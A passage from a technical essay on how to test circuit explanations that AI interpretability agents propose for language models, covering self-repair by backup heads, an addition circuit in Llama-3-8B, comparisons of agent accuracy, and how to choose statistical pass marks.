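| Circuit | Size | Held-out agreement | Average with half replaced |
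|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | 963 edges | 99.00% | 53.02% |
| Year (any later year counts) | 235 edges | 99.67% | 55.73% |
| Acronyms | 8 heads | 87.67% | 48.84% |
| Documentation | 24 edges | 34.00% | 13.36% |

The Mary-and-John circuit fails all three strict tests but gives the model's answer 99% of the time. The equivalence test is too strict for someone who only needs to predict the answer, but the failure matters for predicting the model's confidence, because the circuit's logit difference is usually too low.

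The acronym figure is an average over three letters, and the tester supplies the correct earlier letters each time, so a claim about whole acronyms needs a separate score. About 88% of acronyms would match completely if the errors were concentrated in as few acronyms as possible, but only 63% would if they were spread as widely as possible.

The documentation circuit agrees with the model only 34% of the time in this test, so it doesn't explain most of the model's answers. Replacing half of its edges lowered agreement to 13%, which suggests the edges aren't arbitrary. The discovery algorithms' 24-edge circuits didn't do much better, averaging between 28% and 37%, so 24 edges are probably too few when the tester keeps only the listed edges. Hsu and colleagues kept whole heads, and by that measure the published documentation circuit did better than the algorithms' circuits. A tester could reasonably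 reject the 24 edges as a complete explanation and keep the main heads as candidates for further tests.

The ten InterpBench models provide the best check on the test because their circuits are known. These circuits scored between 97.33% and 100%, so a pass mark of 97% would have accepted them all, but raising it to 99% would have rejected four. True circuits in ordinary models, which lack InterpBench's special training, may well score lower.

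A higher-scoring circuit isn't necessarily more accurate either. In nine of the ten models, the circuits that EAP-IG found scored higher on average than the known circuit, and in the tenth they tied. Part of the reason may be that Geng and colleagues kept every outgoing edge of each component in the known circuit, including edges with no use in the task, while EAP-IG could choose the same number of edges to raise the score.

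### When other components take over

A correct description of a head can fail an ablation test if the rest of the model compensates for its removal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which introduced the Mary-and-John circuit, describes name-mover heads that copy the right name to the output. It also describes backup name-mover heads, which don't normally copy the name but start doing so when the regular name movers are ablated. An agent that correctly described the regular heads might predict that ablating them would stop the model from answering "Mary". If the backup heads kept the model answering "Mary", the test would reject the agent's claim.

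*Copy Suppression* (2023) found that negative heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to, also compensate when the experimenter ablates the name movers. They attend less to the right name and so suppress it less, whereas backup heads attend more to it and promote it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation when they ablated whole attention layers. Their models were trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and would be an obvious explanation for the backups.

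Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this compensation for single heads on ordinary text. They started with a head's direct effect, which is how much its own output adds to the logit of the correct next token, leaving out anything later components do with that output. They then defined

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

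Suppose a head's direct effect is 0.5. Ablating the head should lower the logit by 0.5, but the logit falls by only 0.2. The self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$, so the measured drop is less than half of the head's direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in many later-layer heads across several model families. It was usually incomplete and varied a lot between tokens. On some tokens it more than compensated for removing the head, so the model did better without it. A test on a handful of prompts could easily mismeasure such a head's effect, and even an average over many prompts will understate its direct effect.

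Some self-repair involves no backup component at all. Before producing logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by less and everything left in the stream counts for more. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation, and the head is in the last layer with nothing after it to respond, then

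$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct effect}.$$

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit changes by $0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling may account for about 30% of self-repair. The effect can be especially strong with zero ablation, which is another reason to choose the ablation method in advance.

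A tester can reduce the problem by measuring the direct effect as well as the total effect, by holding later components at their original values during the ablation, or by ablating a head together with its supposed backups. But an agent shouldn't be able to explain away a failed prediction just by saying that another component must have compensated. If it thinks a head has backups, it should name them before the test and predict what will happen when the tester ablates them all.

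### Ten components that add three numbers

The addition circuit in Llama-3-8B shows how much testing one component at a time can miss. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE ten components involved in problems of the form A+B+C, and wrote reference descriptions from their own interventions on 99 prompts that the model answered correctly. They included components that look important but aren't needed, to see whether the agents could identify them. The model's accuracy was 100% before ablation, and the table gives its accuracy after.

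| Component | Reference role | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| Head 16.21 | carries A | 19.2% |
| Head 15.13 | carries B | 37.4% |
| Head 15.3 | main route for C | 74.7% |
| Head 15.31 | backup for C | 98.0% |
| Head 16.1 | second backup for C | no drop |
| MLP 20 | builds an intermediate feature | 73.7% |
| MLP 29 | points to the answer, but redundant | 100% |
| MLP 31 | points to the answer, but redundant | 99.0% |
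| Heads 26.3 and 28.18 (each alone) | point to the answer, but redundant | 100% |

Head 15.31 looks about as unimportant as MLP 31 when tested alone. But if head 15.3 is already ablated, ablating 15.31 as well cuts accuracy from 74.7% to 41.4%, and then ablating 16.1 cuts it to 12.1%.

The backups also weaken patching tests. When Khan and colleagues patched head 16.21 with its activation from a prompt with a different A, the model gave the answer for the new A on 98.0% of prompts. The same experiment worked on 47.5% of prompts for head 15.13 and B, but on only 2.0% for head 15.3 and C. Patching head 15.3 moved the logits towards the new answer, but not far enough for the model to give it. Requiring the exact new answer works well for catching false claims about directions, but here it would reject a correct description of head 15.3. A fairer prediction would be a small shift from patching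 15.3 alone and a larger one from patching all three C heads together.

Three people rated each agent's role descriptions, and the majority decided.

| Model running HyVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Claude and GPT-5.4 generally recognized which late components were redundant. Gemini often assumed that a component caused the answer because its output pointed towards that answer. This mistake is easy to make with MLP 31. When Khan and colleagues decoded its output into tokens, the right answer was among the top five on 56.6% of prompts, yet removing the MLP had little effect. The same reasoning could lead an agent to overlook MLP 20, whose output rarely points to the answer even though removing it lowers accuracy by about 26 points.

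The difference between Claude's 8 and GPT-5.4's 6 could easily be chance with ten components. Gemini's result is harder to attribute to chance, and it is surprising because Gemini's role descriptions were slightly better than Claude's on the small benchmark transformers. An agent's record on models without backups may not predict well how it handles models that have them. The Mary-and-John circuit would be a poor place to check this, since GPT-5 listed head 10.10 as a backup when Haklay and colleagues simply asked it about the circuit.

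### Trading one error for the other

A stricter pass mark rejects more sound claims but accepts fewer wrong ones. As an invented example, suppose an agent submits 1,000 claims, 400 sound and 600 wrong. Each sound claim correctly predicts the results of 92% of interventions, missing the rest because of noise and occasional self-repair. Each wrong claim correctly predicts 75% because it is close to the truth. The tester runs 50 independent interventions for each claim and accepts the claim if the number of correct predictions reaches the pass mark.

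| Correct predictions required | Sound claims rejected (of 400) | Wrong claims accepted (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 50 | 1 | 157 |
| 43 of 50 | 18 | 27 |
| 45 of 50 | 83 | 4 |
| 47 of 50 | 230 | 0 |

If accepting a wrong claim is as bad as rejecting a sound one, the best of these pass marks is 43. If it is ten times as bad, the best is 45, and if it is a hundred times as bad, the best is 47. A researcher looking for ideas to follow up could reasonably choose 43. Someone relying on a circuit to monitor a deployed model should probably accept a test that rejects more than half of the sound claims, especially since the agent can revise a rejected claim and try again on new inputs.

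Running more interventions reduces both errors. With 200 interventions and a pass mark of 172, again 86%, fewer than 1% of sound claims would fail and fewer than 1% of wrong claims would pass. But this only works if sound claims predict better than wrong ones. If backups that the claim didn't mention reduced a sound claim's success rate to 75%, no pass mark could separate it from the wrong claims, and more interventions would only make the test more likely to reject it. The tester would need a different intervention, or the agent would need to include the backups in its claim.

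### Verdicts between pass and fail

Giving a whole circuit a single verdict is also harsh because a claim has many parts. If a sound claim has a 90% chance of passing each of four independent tests, for membership, roles, connections and scope, it has a $0.9^4$, or 66%, chance of passing all four. Claude's account of the addition circuit would fail an all-or-nothing test even though eight of its ten descriptions were correct and none was completely wrong.

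The tester can instead give a verdict on each part of the claim. MLP 20 is a good candidate for being accepted as a member of the circuit without being assigned a role. Ablating it clearly hurts performance, but patching it suggests only that it responds about equally to all three numbers, and even Khan and colleagues' reference description doesn't specify what it computes. That verdict is useful for deciding which components to leave alone while editing the model, but not for reading an intermediate sum from MLP 20.

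The tester can also fairly accept a narrower version of a claim, provided the agent chose that version before the test. For the Mary-and-John task, the agent could submit three nested claims, covering two named people, then two people with any kind of label, then any number of people. The tester would start with the narrowest claim and stop at the first failure. If a false claim has a 5% chance of passing its test, the chance of accepting any false claim stays at 5%, because the tester continues past the first false claim only if that claim passes by luck. Testing all three and keeping whichever passed could raise that chance to 15%.

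Some results should leave a claim unresolved. In the frac_prevs example, 19 correct predictions out of 20 weren't enough to pass because the sample was so small. Calling that a failure guards against accepting a false claim, but it treats a promising claim like a refuted one. The tester could instead fail a claim only when the confidence interval is entirely below the pass mark, and run more interventions when the interval includes the mark. The tester has to set the number of extra rounds in advance, because adding data until a claim passes makes a false claim more likely to pass by chance.

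An unresolved claim shouldn't count as accepted. HyVE also uses its unconfirmed explanations when it describes the whole circuit, so the description should show which roles are tentative. Otherwise a developer could rely on a role that HyVE had failed to confirm.
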